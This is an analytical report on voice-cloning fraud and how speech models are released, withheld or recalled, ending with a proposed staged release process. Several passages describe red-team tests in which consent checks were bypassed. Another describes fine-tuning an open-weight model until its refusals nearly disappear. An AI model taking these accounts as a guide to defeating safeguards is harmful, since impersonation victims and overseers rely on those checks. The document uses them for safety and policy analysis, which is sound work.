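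Pindrop, which sells software for detecting voice fraud, analysed the recording used in the Biden robocall and announced four days after the calls that its analysis pointed to ElevenLabs (Balasubramaniyan, 2024, *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall*). NBC News had reported that identifying the program behind the recording was "nearly impossible". ElevenLabs investigated, traced the audio to a customer and suspended the account, according to an unnamed person cited in Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024).

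The account could be looked up because the model was hosted. Pindrop might also have recognised speech generated by an open-weight model, but there would have been no account to trace.

It didn't prevent the calls, though. ElevenLabs apparently learned of the misuse from Pindrop's findings rather than from its own monitoring, and the primary was over by the time Pindrop published them. A block on cloning the president's voice could have stopped this attempt at the start. The case was also unusually easy to notice, because faked calls from a president make national news within hours. A family that loses $5,000 to someone imitating their grandson will rarely get a forensic analysis of the call.

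The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, fined Kramer $6 million. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) rests on the Truth in Caller ID Act, a law against falsifying the number a call appears to come from, so the fine punished how he placed the calls more than the voice cloning. The FCC also fined the telecom company that transmitted the calls, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

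In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of all criminal charges, including voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). He lost a separate civil case when he failed to appear in court, and in November a federal judge ordered him to pay $22,500 to three voters. He said he would not pay that or the $6 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Political Consultant Whose AI Robocalls Mimicked Biden Defies Court Order* (2025).

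In the civil case, the League of Women Voters (2025) described spending its own resources to reassure citizens that voting in the primary would not affect their vote in November. ElevenLabs could close an account within days, but it could not undo such confusion among voters.

### Tests of what the services allow

Four months after the robocall, some of the most popular voice cloning tools still let users impersonate political leaders despite their guardrails, according to a study covered in Huo (2024), *It’s quick and easy to clone famous politicians’ voices, despite safeguards*.

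In a study published in March 2025, Consumer Reports tested six voice cloning products, chosen from companies that charged little or nothing and took different approaches to preventing misuse. Researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice from publicly available audio. According to Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

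| Product | What it required | How well the requirement worked |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo | A ticked box or similar statement | The researchers easily made a clone |
| Resemble AI | A recording made in real time | The researchers played existing audio from a computer |
| Descript | A recorded consent statement | Hard to fake without a clone from another service |

Brookman counts Resemble AI among the two companies that made misuse harder, but the NBC News account, on NBC Miami's website, puts it among five whose safeguards were easy to bypass. So one or two of the six had a meaningful barrier, depending on whether a check that a loudspeaker can defeat counts. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reported that Consumer Reports considered even Descript's check easy to bypass.

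The companies also collected different amounts of information about their customers. Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked for only a name and email address. ElevenLabs charged $5 to make a clone, and payments can usually be traced. It was therefore probably better able to identify a fraudster afterwards than Descript, even though Descript had the best consent check and ElevenLabs checked almost nothing beforehand. Brookman recommends that companies both verify consent and collect credit card details.

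The test covered only six products and one employee's voice. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the test relied partly on companies' own reports and that some companies did not reply. It is therefore a poor guide to the industry as a whole. These limits matter less for individual products, since a single unauthorised clone is enough to show that a product allows unauthorised cloning.

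At least one company, Speechify, had changed little by the following year. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America (2026), an association of consumer groups, filed a complaint about Speechify with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general. For the federation's *Draft Complaint* (2026), law students at the University of California, Los Angeles, opened free and paid accounts and tried to misuse them.

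Speechify had begun asking users to read a script aloud, but the students found that it accepted a pre-recorded clip with different words. They could also skip the script by uploading a file, which only required ticking a box. Two and a half years after the New Hampshire robocall, they cloned Biden's voice from a speech and had it deliver the same message.

The students also tried scripts from well-known scams, including an unpaid delivery fee, a boss who needs gift cards and a grandchild who needs bail. The software read them all, in both cloned and ready-made voices, without a warning. Speechify sold cloning only to subscribers, at $19 a month billed a year in advance, but the students found that a cloned voice also worked in the free product.

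These are allegations from an organisation that wants regulators to act, not court findings, but they are specific and a regulator could easily repeat the tests. They also show why a list of safeguards on a company's website is weak evidence that they work. Anyone who saw Speechify's script prompt and consent box might assume that the software checked the answers.

ElevenLabs also partnered with Reality Defender, which makes deepfake detectors, around the time of the 2025 test, according to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*. Better detection could help listeners recognise cloned speech, but it doesn't establish whether the speaker agreed to the cloning.

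### How much misuse the controls have prevented

It is much harder to tell whether strict controls have reduced fraud. OpenAI gave Voice Engine to partners it trusted, so even if none of them misused it, that would be weak evidence of what the public would have done with the same access. A fraudster who could not get Voice Engine could also clone a voice with ElevenLabs for $5, or with Lovo for free.

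National fraud figures don't show how much fraud involves voice cloning. Americans lost nearly $3 billion to imposter scams in 2024, according to Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down on AI voice*, and the Consumer Federation of America cites $3.5 billion for 2025. These figures cover any fraud in which someone pretends to be a person or organisation the victim trusts, and many such scams involve no cloned voice. NBC News found little research on how often scammers use AI audio.

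Brookman's testimony includes several accounts from people who received such calls. One New Yorker went to the bank for $5,000 and didn't believe the teller's warning, "as I was sure it was my grandson's voice". The distress is convincing, but the account doesn't show how the caller made the voice. People fell for calls from fake grandchildren before voice cloning existed, and few victims have a recording that an expert could examine.

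Brookman says that fraudsters mostly use commercial tools, many of them free or cheap, rather than build their own. If so, stricter checks by the companies that host these tools could prevent a lot of harm. But he was speaking in May 2025 about AI fraud of all kinds, and free cloning software has improved since. If every host adopted Microsoft's rules, some fraudsters would switch to a program on their own laptop and others would probably give up, but nobody has measured how many would do either.

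### The privacy cost of hosting

To clone a voice on a server, the user must send the host a recording of it. A consent check adds a second recording, and payment details connect both to a name. This makes fraud easier to trace, but it also creates a collection of voices that someone could steal. People can't change their voice after a theft as they would a password, and a thief with free software needs only a few seconds of audio to clone it. The added risk is small for a broadcaster, whose voice is already public, and larger for someone who has never posted a video.

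Hosts keep these recordings for different lengths of time. OpenAI offers some customers Zero Data Retention, under which it does not store the content of their requests. This arrangement can cover speech generated with its GPT-Live model, but not the creation of a voice. A clinic could therefore arrange for OpenAI not to keep what a patient says, though OpenAI would still have to keep the patient's voice.

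xAI stores the original recording so that the customer can download it again, and removes it when the customer deletes the voice. Microsoft requires businesses to let their users withdraw a voice at any time. PatientDesk AI deletes the recordings for its more accurate clones seven days after training and keeps customers' voice data in the European Union. It calculates the numbers for speaker matching in memory and doesn't store them.

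Short retention makes misuse harder to investigate. If a victim complains a month after a fraudulent call, PatientDesk AI will still have the user's statement of consent but not the uploaded recordings, which might have shown that the voice came from a podcast.

Monitoring what people generate creates a similar conflict. Speechify's privacy policy states that its employees do not monitor user content, and the Consumer Federation of America treats this as evidence of poor moderation. That policy also benefits people such as a dyslexic person who uses Speechify to read private letters aloud. Software could scan for common scam scripts without employees reading anything, but it would still have to examine every letter.

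Apple's Personal Voice largely avoids the problem because the phone creates the voice and generates the speech itself, but the owner has to be able to read ten phrases. The patient whose doctors used a school video might not have managed that. Her family would then have had to send her recording to a hosted service, which could watch for misuse of her voice, or use an open model such as Pocket TTS. The open model could run on their own computer and keep the recording private, but nobody would check whether they cloned anyone else's voice.

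## Speech models withheld, partly released or recalled

The hosts of these voice services kept their weights private, a choice that is much easier to reverse than publishing a cloning model. In 2024 Amazon and Microsoft each described a new model in a paper but withheld the weights. Two other developers published a model with one part missing, and in 2025 Microsoft published a model in full and then tried to withdraw it. Running cost had little to do with these decisions, because most of the models fit on a single gaming graphics card.

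### BASE TTS and VALL-E 2

Amazon announced BASE TTS, a text-to-speech model, in February 2024. In *BASE TTS*, Łajszczak, Cámbara and colleagues (2024) described it as the largest such model to date, with 1 billion weights and 100,000 hours of training speech. It could imitate a speaker from a few seconds of audio. They suggested it could recreate the voices of people who had lost their speech to an accident or illness, with informed consent and a privacy review.

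Amazon published the paper, some audio samples and a set of difficult test sentences, but not the model. It said it had "decided against open-sourcing this model as a precautionary measure" because people might misuse the voice cloning.

Cost would not have kept people from running BASE TTS. Its weights are only about 2 gigabytes, and on an older data-centre chip it made about 20 seconds of speech in 17.8 seconds. A gaming graphics card could probably also have produced speech in real time.

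The paper also allows a rough estimate of the marginal risk, because Łajszczak and colleagues compared BASE TTS with three models that anyone could already download.

| Model | Similarity to the speaker | Wrong words |
|---|---|---|
| BASE TTS | 92.7% | 6.5% |
| Bark | 91.7% | 19.2% |
| Tortoise | 90.3% | 8.0% |
| YourTTS | 90.1% | 16.3% |

Listeners also rated BASE TTS about 5 to 10 points out of 100 more natural than Tortoise. So in early 2024 an impersonator could already get almost as close a likeness with Tortoise, though with a less natural delivery. A small difference in a software score might still matter if the listener is a suspicious relative. But on these figures, people could probably have used Tortoise to attempt most of the impersonation that Amazon's precaution was meant to prevent.

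Microsoft described VALL-E 2 in June 2024. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported in *VALL-E 2* that it was the first model of its kind to reach "human parity", meaning that its speech scored better than real recordings for accuracy, naturalness and similarity to the speaker. They noted that this result came from only two collections of test recordings.

The model's developers called it "purely a research project" and had no plans to put it in a product or open it to the public. In the same paragraph they named two risks, fooling voice identification and impersonating a specific person, but did not explicitly give these as the reason for keeping it private. They said that real-world use of such a model should include a procedure to make sure the speaker approves and a detector for synthetic speech.

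### Rebuilding VALL-E from its paper

A developer that publishes a paper gives away much of the method even if it keeps the weights. The first VALL-E, which Microsoft described in January 2023, is a good example. It could clone a voice from a three-second recording, in four steps:

1. A codec called EnCodec, which another group had already released, turns the recording into eight parallel streams of codes.
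2. The first of two neural networks receives the codes and the text. It continues the first stream, one code at a time, as if the same person had gone on to read the text.
3. The second network fills in the other seven streams.
4. EnCodec turns all eight streams back into sound.

Microsoft published the design of VALL-E but not the software or the weights. In *VALL-E Revisited*, Bozik, Verberne and Borekens (2024), of Leiden University and the company Daisys AI, built their own version from Microsoft's paper. They trained it on 221 hours of speech, compared with Microsoft's 60,000, and made the second network smaller. They reported that it still produced high-quality speech, and they put samples online for comparison with Microsoft's.

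It was hard to tell whether the model was learning properly, the second network was unstable during training, and one small difference between training and use made the speech unintelligible. A fraudster without experience in machine learning would probably have given up. But once one capable team succeeds and publishes its weights, others can use the model without knowing how to train one.

The study is a short abstract with no listening or similarity scores, so it can't establish that the copy imitates people as well as the original. But it casts doubt on whether a huge collection of recordings protects a model from being copied when its design is public. Chen and colleagues later described how they had fixed the first VALL-E's instability and slow speed, and anyone rebuilding the model could read about those improvements too.

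As with GPT-2, withholding the weights delayed replication. Bozik and colleagues' version appeared more than a year after Microsoft's paper. But the delay did little to protect potential victims, because Tortoise had been available since 2022. To restrict the ability for longer, Microsoft and other developers would all have had to keep their methods secret.

### Tortoise and Voxtral: publishing all but one part

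Some developers release a working model but withhold the part that enables the riskiest use. James Betker, who built Tortoise, published its weights but withheld its VQVAE, a network that turns recordings into the codes a speech model learns from. Without it, people could run Tortoise but could not easily fine-tune it on new recordings.

In the online discussion *How was this fine-tuned?*, vdruts asked whether the fine-tuning tools would be released later. The developer replied that he had withheld the part "you would need to (easily) perform fine-tunes", but gave no reason. The word "easily" suggests that he expected withholding it to slow people down rather than stop them.

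Tortoise could already imitate a speaker from a few short clips, as its similarity score in Amazon's test shows, so the gap also had little to do with impersonation. Fine-tuning can improve the likeness, but mainly for people with many hours of audio online.

Mistral, a French AI company, withheld a more relevant part of Voxtral TTS, a model it launched in March 2026. The model speaks nine languages and can clone a voice from three seconds of audio, according to *Voxtral TTS* (2026). An encoder turns the voice sample into codes, with 12.5 sets of 37 codes for each second of audio. The rest of the model then produces new codes in the same voice, and a decoder turns them into sound.

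The public version of Mistral's Voxtral text-to-speech model lacks the encoder needed to add new voices. Mistral's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, the download page for the weights, offers 20 preset voices and directs anyone who wants a different one to the company's hosted service. *Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603*, a guide from vLLM, an open-source project for running models, confirms that the software returns an error if a user supplies a voice sample, because the encoder's weights are missing.

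Mistral did not present this as a safeguard. The abstract of *Voxtral TTS* announces the release of the weights without mentioning the gap. Mistral's launch announcement, *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026), describes the public version only as a model "with several reference voices".

Business reasons may explain the gap better than safety does. On the Latent Space podcast, Mistral's head of audio research, Pavan Kumar Reddy, described the main use of cloning as giving each business a voice of its own, which businesses pay for. In Mistral's own tests, listeners preferred Voxtral to a rival ElevenLabs model 58.3% of the time with each company's standard voices and 68.4% of the time with cloned ones. Mistral kept cloning, where its lead was larger, on its own servers.

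The new Voxtral model's licence also forbids commercial use, which the licence for earlier Voxtral models allowed, according to Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* (2026). Businesses have to use the hosted version, which costs $0.016 per 1,000 characters. Slator also reported that developers complained about the missing voice customisation.

Because Mistral has not published Voxtral's encoder, cloning with the model now normally goes through the company's servers, where it could check for consent but appears to do little checking. In *Voices*, its guide to the hosted feature, Mistral forbids cloning without explicit consent but requires customers to supply only a name for the voice and an audio sample. The guide lists no field for a consent recording. Mistral could add a check later and apply it to every customer, which would be impossible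 if it had published the encoder.

People still use and alter the model without its encoder. Mistral's page shows 86,736 downloads in one month and lists four fine-tuned versions and 12 compressed ones. The model needs a graphics card with at least 16 gigabytes of memory, which many gaming computers have. Anyone who has downloaded the model can also try to replace the encoder for as long as they like without Mistral knowing. But a fraudster has little reason to do so, because Pocket TTS can already clone voices on a laptop.

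### VibeVoice, day by day

Fourteen months after the VALL-E 2 paper, Microsoft released VibeVoice, a voice-cloning model, without either of the protections its own researchers had asked for. VibeVoice can generate conversations of up to 90 minutes with up to four speakers, and users can supply a recording for each voice. The dates in this timeline come from Microsoft's project page, *VibeVoice* (2025), and from vibevoice-community (2025), a group of volunteers who maintain a copy.

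| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 August 2025 | Microsoft publishes VibeVoice |
| 26 August | It adds the weights of the larger version |
| 4 September | Volunteers make a backup after Microsoft removes the code and models |
| 5 September | Microsoft restores the project page without the code and explains the removal |
| 3 December | It publishes a smaller successor without voice cloning |
| 4 December | The volunteers add the successor to their copy |

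The larger version was therefore officially available for only about nine days. Microsoft explained that it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". It did not describe these uses or say how many it had found, so outsiders can't tell whether they involved fraud, fake celebrity recordings or something less serious.

Microsoft had released VibeVoice under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, alter and share the software as long as they keep the copyright notice. The volunteers cite this licence as the basis for their copy. They have added unofficial tools for fine-tuning the model on a new language or voice, so people can now do more with VibeVoice than they could before the recall. The volunteers also added a setting that turns voice cloning off, but each user decides whether to use it.

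Copies of the larger version's weights were still online in August 2026. One of them, *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*, works with the popular Transformers library, which makes it easier to install than the original. Another is a copy of a copy, and its page includes a thank-you to the user who first re-uploaded the weights.

Microsoft's recall was also incomplete. In August 2026, Microsoft was offering the weights of the smaller version, *VibeVoice-1.5B*, which can also clone a voice from a recording. The project page links to these weights but marks the online demonstration as disabled. Microsoft either left the smaller version up or restored it later, and has not explained why that version is acceptable.

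Microsoft has changed its explanation. In a December 2025 copy of the project page, *VibeVoice* (2025), the company said it had disabled the project "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". It now says only that it removed the code. Microsoft could not have met the original condition, because it can't prevent misuse of files on other people's computers.

The recall may still have done some good. It removed the best-known download page for the larger version and signaled to businesses that Microsoft no longer endorsed the code. Some people who had only heard of VibeVoice in the news probably didn't look for a copy, but anyone who searched for one could still get it.

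### Safeguards on the model card

When Microsoft published VibeVoice, it listed several protections on the model card, the page that describes a model and its limits. One of the re-uploaded copies, *VibeVoice*, reproduces the card for the larger version. The table compares how these protections would work on Microsoft's servers with how they work on a copy.

| Protection on the card | If Microsoft hosted the model | On somebody else's copy |
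|---|---|---|
| A spoken notice in every file that AI generated it | Microsoft could add it to all audio | It stays only if the user keeps it |
| An inaudible watermark | Microsoft could add it to all audio | It stays only if the user keeps it |
| Logs of requests, to detect patterns of abuse | Microsoft could search them and close accounts | Microsoft receives no requests to log |
| A ban on impersonating people without recorded consent | Microsoft could ask for the recording | Microsoft has to trust the user |
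| Fixes when someone reports a problem | Each fix would reach every user | A fix reaches only those who install it |

The spoken notice is the most useful of these for a potential victim because it needs no detector and works over a bad phone line. For the same reason, a fraudster has the most to gain from removing it. When VibeVoice came out, the technology news site The Decoder listed the notice and the watermark under "Built-in safeguards". This was fair for Microsoft's own software, but readers could easily have assumed that the protections would stay in place no matter who ran the model.

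It is harder to understand how Microsoft logged requests. According to the card, it recorded them in hashed form, turning each one into a code that hides the original text. Microsoft could do this for a demonstration on its own servers, but not for someone running the downloaded model at home, unless the software secretly sent data back to the company, which would have alarmed honest users.

According to the model card, Microsoft did not license VibeVoice for cloning a real person's voice without explicit, recorded consent. But the MIT licence contains no such restriction, so the card's ban probably adds little to the ordinary laws against fraud and impersonation.

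### A successor with supplied voices

Microsoft took a different approach with VibeVoice-Realtime, which it published in December 2025. The model has about half a billion weights and starts speaking about 300 milliseconds after it receives text. Users can't supply a recording to imitate and have to choose from voices that Microsoft has already converted into the form the model needs. Microsoft said it did this to reduce the risk of deepfakes and to make the model respond faster.

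Like Mistral, Microsoft left out the part that processes a new voice. The model card, *VibeVoice Realtime 0.5B*, lists this first among its protections and says it keeps users from adding their own voices. The list still includes the spoken notice and the watermark but not logging, which makes it more realistic for a model that people run themselves.

Nobody can clone a voice with VibeVoice-Realtime without first replacing the missing part. Casual misuse therefore takes much more effort than it does under the protections on the original model card, such as the watermark, which works only if users leave it in place. A skilled engineer could probably replace the missing part before long, and the older versions of VibeVoice can still clone voices.

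Later in December, Microsoft also made the restriction easier for honest users to accept by adding voices in nine other languages and 11 styles of English voice, so fewer people would need to make their own. Anyone who still wanted a custom voice could contact the team. This lets Microsoft ask whose voice it is, but a patient who is losing their speech has to wait for a reply.

Microsoft has continued to publish other speech models openly. In January 2026 it released VibeVoice-ASR, which transcribes up to an hour of conversation and marks who spoke and when. People could misuse it for surveillance, but they can't use it to imitate anyone. Microsoft seems to have decided to restrict voice cloning rather than speech technology in general.

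### How far a few cases can be generalised

VibeVoice is strong evidence, even as a single case, that a developer can't recall a model once other people have copies. One surviving copy is enough to defeat a recall, and several copies of VibeVoice survived, including one that volunteers were actively improving.

The known cases are a poor guide to how often developers withhold or recall speech models, or how often copies of recalled models survive. VibeVoice came from a famous company and attracted attention immediately, so people had a reason to save it. If a little-known developer published a cloning model and deleted it a week later, perhaps nobody would have a copy or write about it. Amazon's decision not to release its model is on record because its engineers wrote a paper, but companies that quietly make the same decision leave no record. A researcher could get a better estimate of recalls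 by listing every speech model published in a given month and checking a year later which ones their developers had withdrawn and which of those were still available elsewhere.

These cases provide even less evidence about harm. Microsoft did not disclose the misuse that led to the recall, and nobody has counted the frauds committed with the copies. Download figures are a poor measure of harm. One re-uploaded copy of VibeVoice had three downloads in a month, but hardly anyone may have wanted the model, or most people may have got it elsewhere. Even one of those three downloads could have gone to a criminal who made hundreds of calls.

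In the original VibeVoice model card, Microsoft undertook to publish statistics from its request logs every three months. For a downloadable model, such statistics would leave out nearly all use. But hosts such as OpenAI, ElevenLabs and Mistral could provide better evidence by publishing the number of cloning requests they refuse and the number of complaints they confirm. These figures would at least show how common attempted misuse is on their own services.

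### Why some developers publish cloning models

The VoiceCraft team published its model, which edits recordings and clones voices, in 2024 and argued that openness speeds up countermeasures. People who design detectors and watermarks can then make their own test speech instead of relying on samples from a company that chooses who gets them.

Withholding a model or its code also makes it harder to check the developer's results. Łajszczak and colleagues could not compare BASE TTS with VALL-E because Microsoft had not released it, and other researchers can't compare their own models with BASE TTS because Łajszczak and colleagues withheld it too. They also called for research into how well speech models represent ethnic and linguistic minorities, but outsiders can't test BASE TTS for this. Bozik and colleagues gave the lack of public code as one reason for rebuilding VALL-E. They also hoped that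 a model needing less data would help speakers of languages with few recordings.

Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, made a broader case for openness in the Latent Space interview. He had earlier helped release Meta's LLaMA language models. He credited open models with letting university researchers develop new training methods, such as direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of good and bad answers so that it favours the good ones. He also said that a future in which a few companies decide who may use the best models is "scary". He said this the week Mistral launched Voxtral without its encoder, so even a company committed to openness may hold back the part that clones voices.

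Direct preference optimisation, which he credits to open research, has also improved voice cloning. Mistral used it to train Voxtral, partly to make its speech sound more like the person in the sample. Openness helps people who build cloning models as well as those who build defences, and it is not obvious who gains more.

People who want to misuse a released model can act faster than researchers can build defences against it. Microsoft discovered misuse of VibeVoice within about ten days, which is hardly enough time to collect samples, train a detector and get banks to install it. Even when models are available, researchers do not always use them. The main test collections for detectors still lacked fakes from the generators of 2024 and 2025, many of which were public.

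The case for releasing a speech model is stronger when it imitates people no better than the models already available, because researchers can study it while fraudsters gain little. By Amazon's own figures, BASE TTS came close to meeting this condition for likeness to the speaker's voice, but not for naturalness. A model that could imitate someone convincingly from a much shorter or noisier recording than existing tools need would clearly not meet it.

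## What a responsible release process would involve

In a responsible release process, a developer takes the steps it can reverse before those it can't, and decides in advance what evidence would stop each step. Microsoft found out how people were misusing VibeVoice only after it had published the weights. If it had hosted the model for a few months first, it could have learned this while it could still act on it.

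| Step | Who decides | On what evidence | What would stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assess misuse and marginal risk | Safety reviewers who don't report to the product team | Tests against the best free tools | The model makes a serious harm much easier, and nobody knows how to contain it |
| 2. Estimate how long the cost barrier will last | Engineers | Memory needed, rental prices, progress of rival models | Nothing by itself, but a plan that relies on an expired barrier fails |
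| 3. Choose hosted access, partial release or open distribution | Management; for any weights, the reviewers must also agree | Steps 1 and 2, plus tests on deliberately altered copies | For weights, a serious risk that only the developer's server can contain |
| 4. Attach and test safeguards | The reviewers | Attacks by people paid to succeed | The attackers keep getting through |
| 5. Widen access in stages | Management and the reviewers | The record of the previous stage | Unexplained misuse, or too few uses to judge |
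| 6. Monitor, trace and respond | A named team that can suspend the service | Logs and complaints | Nobody can switch the feature off quickly |
| 7. Give outside researchers access | An independent body, where one exists | The researchers' own findings | A serious flaw that the developer can't fix |
| 8. Prepare the public and institutions | The developer, with banks, phone companies and regulators | The date from step 2 | For weights that add a new ability, institutions that aren't ready for it |

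The steps overlap. Outside researchers, for instance, are most useful before the public gets access.

The second column matters because a company that has spent a year building a model wants to launch it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has an internal Safety Advisory Group recommend safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversee those decisions. The leaders can therefore overrule the safety group. That is tolerable for a hosted model, since they can quickly reverse the decision. It would be safer to require both the safety group and the leaders to agree before publishing weights, which can't be recalled.

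### Measuring what a release adds

The harm a release adds depends on what people can already do, so a developer has to compare its model with the best tools that anyone can download. For voice cloning, a rough estimate has two parts:

added frauds = (existing attempts × rise in success rate) + (new attempts × new success rate)

Suppose fraudsters make 1,000 attempts a month with free software and 20% succeed. A new model raises the success rate to 25% and, because it is easier to use, attracts another 200 attempts. That adds 100 successful frauds a month, 50 from the existing attempts and 50 from the new ones. A comparison of sound quality would miss the second 50, which come from people who found the older tools too awkward.

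Nobody knows how many fraud attempts there are, but a developer can partly measure how much its model would help a fraudster. It could play cloned voices over a phone line to people who know the speaker, and count how often they accept a clone from its own model and from the best free one. It should repeat the test with clones made from short, noisy recordings, since a fraudster may have nothing better. It could also time how long people who have never cloned a voice take to make a usable clone with each model.

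The developer should choose its limit before it sees the results. Otherwise, as the launch date approaches, somebody will argue that a result of 30% is close enough to a limit of 25%.

The developer can then use the estimate of the cost barrier to set a date by which others will probably be able to run a comparable model. For a cloning model that fits on a laptop, that date has already passed. For the reasoning of a large conversational system, recent lags suggest that something comparable will run at home in six to twelve months. Anyone willing to rent a server could run an equally good open model in only about four. The developer should plan around the four months, because organised criminals can rent servers. When the date arrives, the developer should repeat the risk assessment, since both the value of its controls and the marginal risk of publishing will have changed.

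### Publishing weights as a separate decision

Hosted access is the sensible default for a model that could do serious harm, because the developer can still publish the weights later. Partial release, like full release, is irreversible. Mistral can't take back the parts of Voxtral it has published, although it can still release the missing encoder.

A decision to publish a model's weights also needs different evidence from a decision to host it. Tests of a hosted model can include its filters and consent checks. Once people have the weights, they can remove those safeguards and train the model further, so the developer has to test how the model behaves after such changes.

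In August 2025, before publishing its open-weight language models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI examined whether attackers could fine-tune the larger one to a level of danger that OpenAI calls "High", according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI also examined whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

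*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers took the role of an attacker who had technical skill and computing time worth millions of dollars, but lacked the means to train such a model from scratch.

1. They gave the model extra training that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its general ability hardly changed.
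2. For biology, they trained it to search the web while answering expert questions, and to find errors that another model had planted in laboratory instructions.
3. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles of the kind used in security competitions, with access to a command line and the web.
4. They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below "High". For biology, they also used three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

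| Test | Result for the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|
| Questions about creating biological threats | Rose from 0, because the released model refused to answer, to above the expert level of about 20% |
| Practical biological know-how | One point above o3 |
| Finding errors in laboratory instructions | Below o3 and below human experts |
| Four biology tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit | About level with o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web access |
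| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Below o3; by the researchers' estimate, it would need 367 tries at each puzzle to solve 75% |
| Attacks on simulated computer networks | 0% without hints |

The Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached "High", and OpenAI published the model. On most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss.

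The first result in the table is the best argument for this kind of test, because anyone who tested only the released version would have recorded a score of 0. A developer would make the same mistake by testing an open speech model only with the watermark and consent check in place, and then reporting that nobody managed to make an untraceable clone.

The other results are weaker evidence, because a failed attack doesn't prove that a better one would fail. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools were simple. OpenAI had to base its decision on the methods available in August 2025, and attackers have years to find better ones. On the other hand, the researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added. OpenAI judged its own test when it had a product to launch, although SecureBio's involvement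 reduces that concern a little.

They also checked a safeguard that is supposed to survive publication, which is removing material from the training data. OpenAI had removed about half of the material in several biology datasets before training gpt-oss, but the model still did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model trained on the unfiltered data. Similarly, leaving a person's recordings out of a speech model's training data hardly stops the model from imitating their voice.

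Wallace and colleagues warn against looking only at marginal risk, because small increases can add up to a dangerous level. Suppose a speech company publishes a model only if it fools a speaker's relatives at most 5 percentage points more often than the best free tool does. Ten successive releases that each add 3 points would all pass, but together they would add 30. The company therefore also needs an absolute limit above which it won't publish a model, however small the latest increase.

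An equivalent test for a speech model would be much cheaper, because the models are smaller. The developer could give a few engineers a month and a modest budget to:

- replace a part that it plans to withhold;
- retrain the model on many hours of one person's speech;
- remove the watermark;
- restore a voice that it has trained the model to forget.

If testers can remove the model's safeguards by retraining it for a sum that a fraud group could afford, the developer should assess the altered model without counting those safeguards as protection. This test matters even for models that offer only preset voices. Lu and colleagues trained a 19-million-weight model on hundreds of hours of particular speakers' speech, and it copied those speakers well.

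### Widening access in stages

Before outsiders use a hosted model, the developer should pay people to defeat its safeguards and let them attack the whole system at once. Most published error rates come from tests in which people with no money at stake attacked one safeguard at a time.

The stages can begin inside the company, with one review before staff use the model and another before outsiders do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* extends the company's risk process to some internal uses, where the concern is that a model might evade human oversight. A more ordinary concern with a cloning model would be that an employee could use it to imitate a customer or colleague, especially as staff accounts may have fewer limits than public ones.

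Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview is one example of an external stage. In April 2026 the company gave this language model only to selected partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). The partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, which together maintain much of the software that attackers would target.

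Anthropic monitored the partners for misuse but did not block their requests, according to *Project Glasswing*, a set of notes on the model's documentation. That makes sense here because a filter that stops attackers from looking for flaws would also stop defenders. A speech developer could also monitor requests without blocking them for companies that build detectors, which need realistic fakes of many voices to train on.

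Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it wasn't selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Readers could examine the company's evidence without access to the model, though they had to rely on Anthropic's account of the tests.

Some people suspected marketing. InfoQ (2026) reported on a Reddit discussion in which commenters compared the announcement to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2.

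The restricted stage lasted about nine weeks. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. So a developer can use a restricted stage to prepare a different product for the public, with filters that the first users didn't need. It is harder to say whether the nine weeks prevented any attacks, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

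A quiet first stage can also mislead. If partners clone *n* voices and the developer finds no misuse, the true rate of misuse could still plausibly be as high as:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 300 voice clones without misuse, the misuse rate could still be 1%. At that rate, a million clones made by the public would include 10,000 cases of misuse. The real figure might be higher, because the developer picked partners it trusted, as OpenAI did with Voice Engine. The first public stage should therefore also be small, with a cap on new voices that rises only while misuse stays rare.

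### After the launch

Someone has to be able to suspend voice cloning at any hour without calling a meeting. That person needs a written rule for when to do so, for example after two confirmed impersonations that passed the consent check in the same way. The team also has to decide how long to keep logs. A few months would cover most frauds that victims notice, without building up years of recordings that would attract thieves.

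Outside researchers should be able to test the same version the public uses and publish what they find. The Consumer Reports and Speechify investigations required little more than ordinary accounts, so a developer could allow such tests by promising not to ban people for them. Deeper tests require the developer's help, and a developer that chooses its own testers will be tempted to choose friendly ones.

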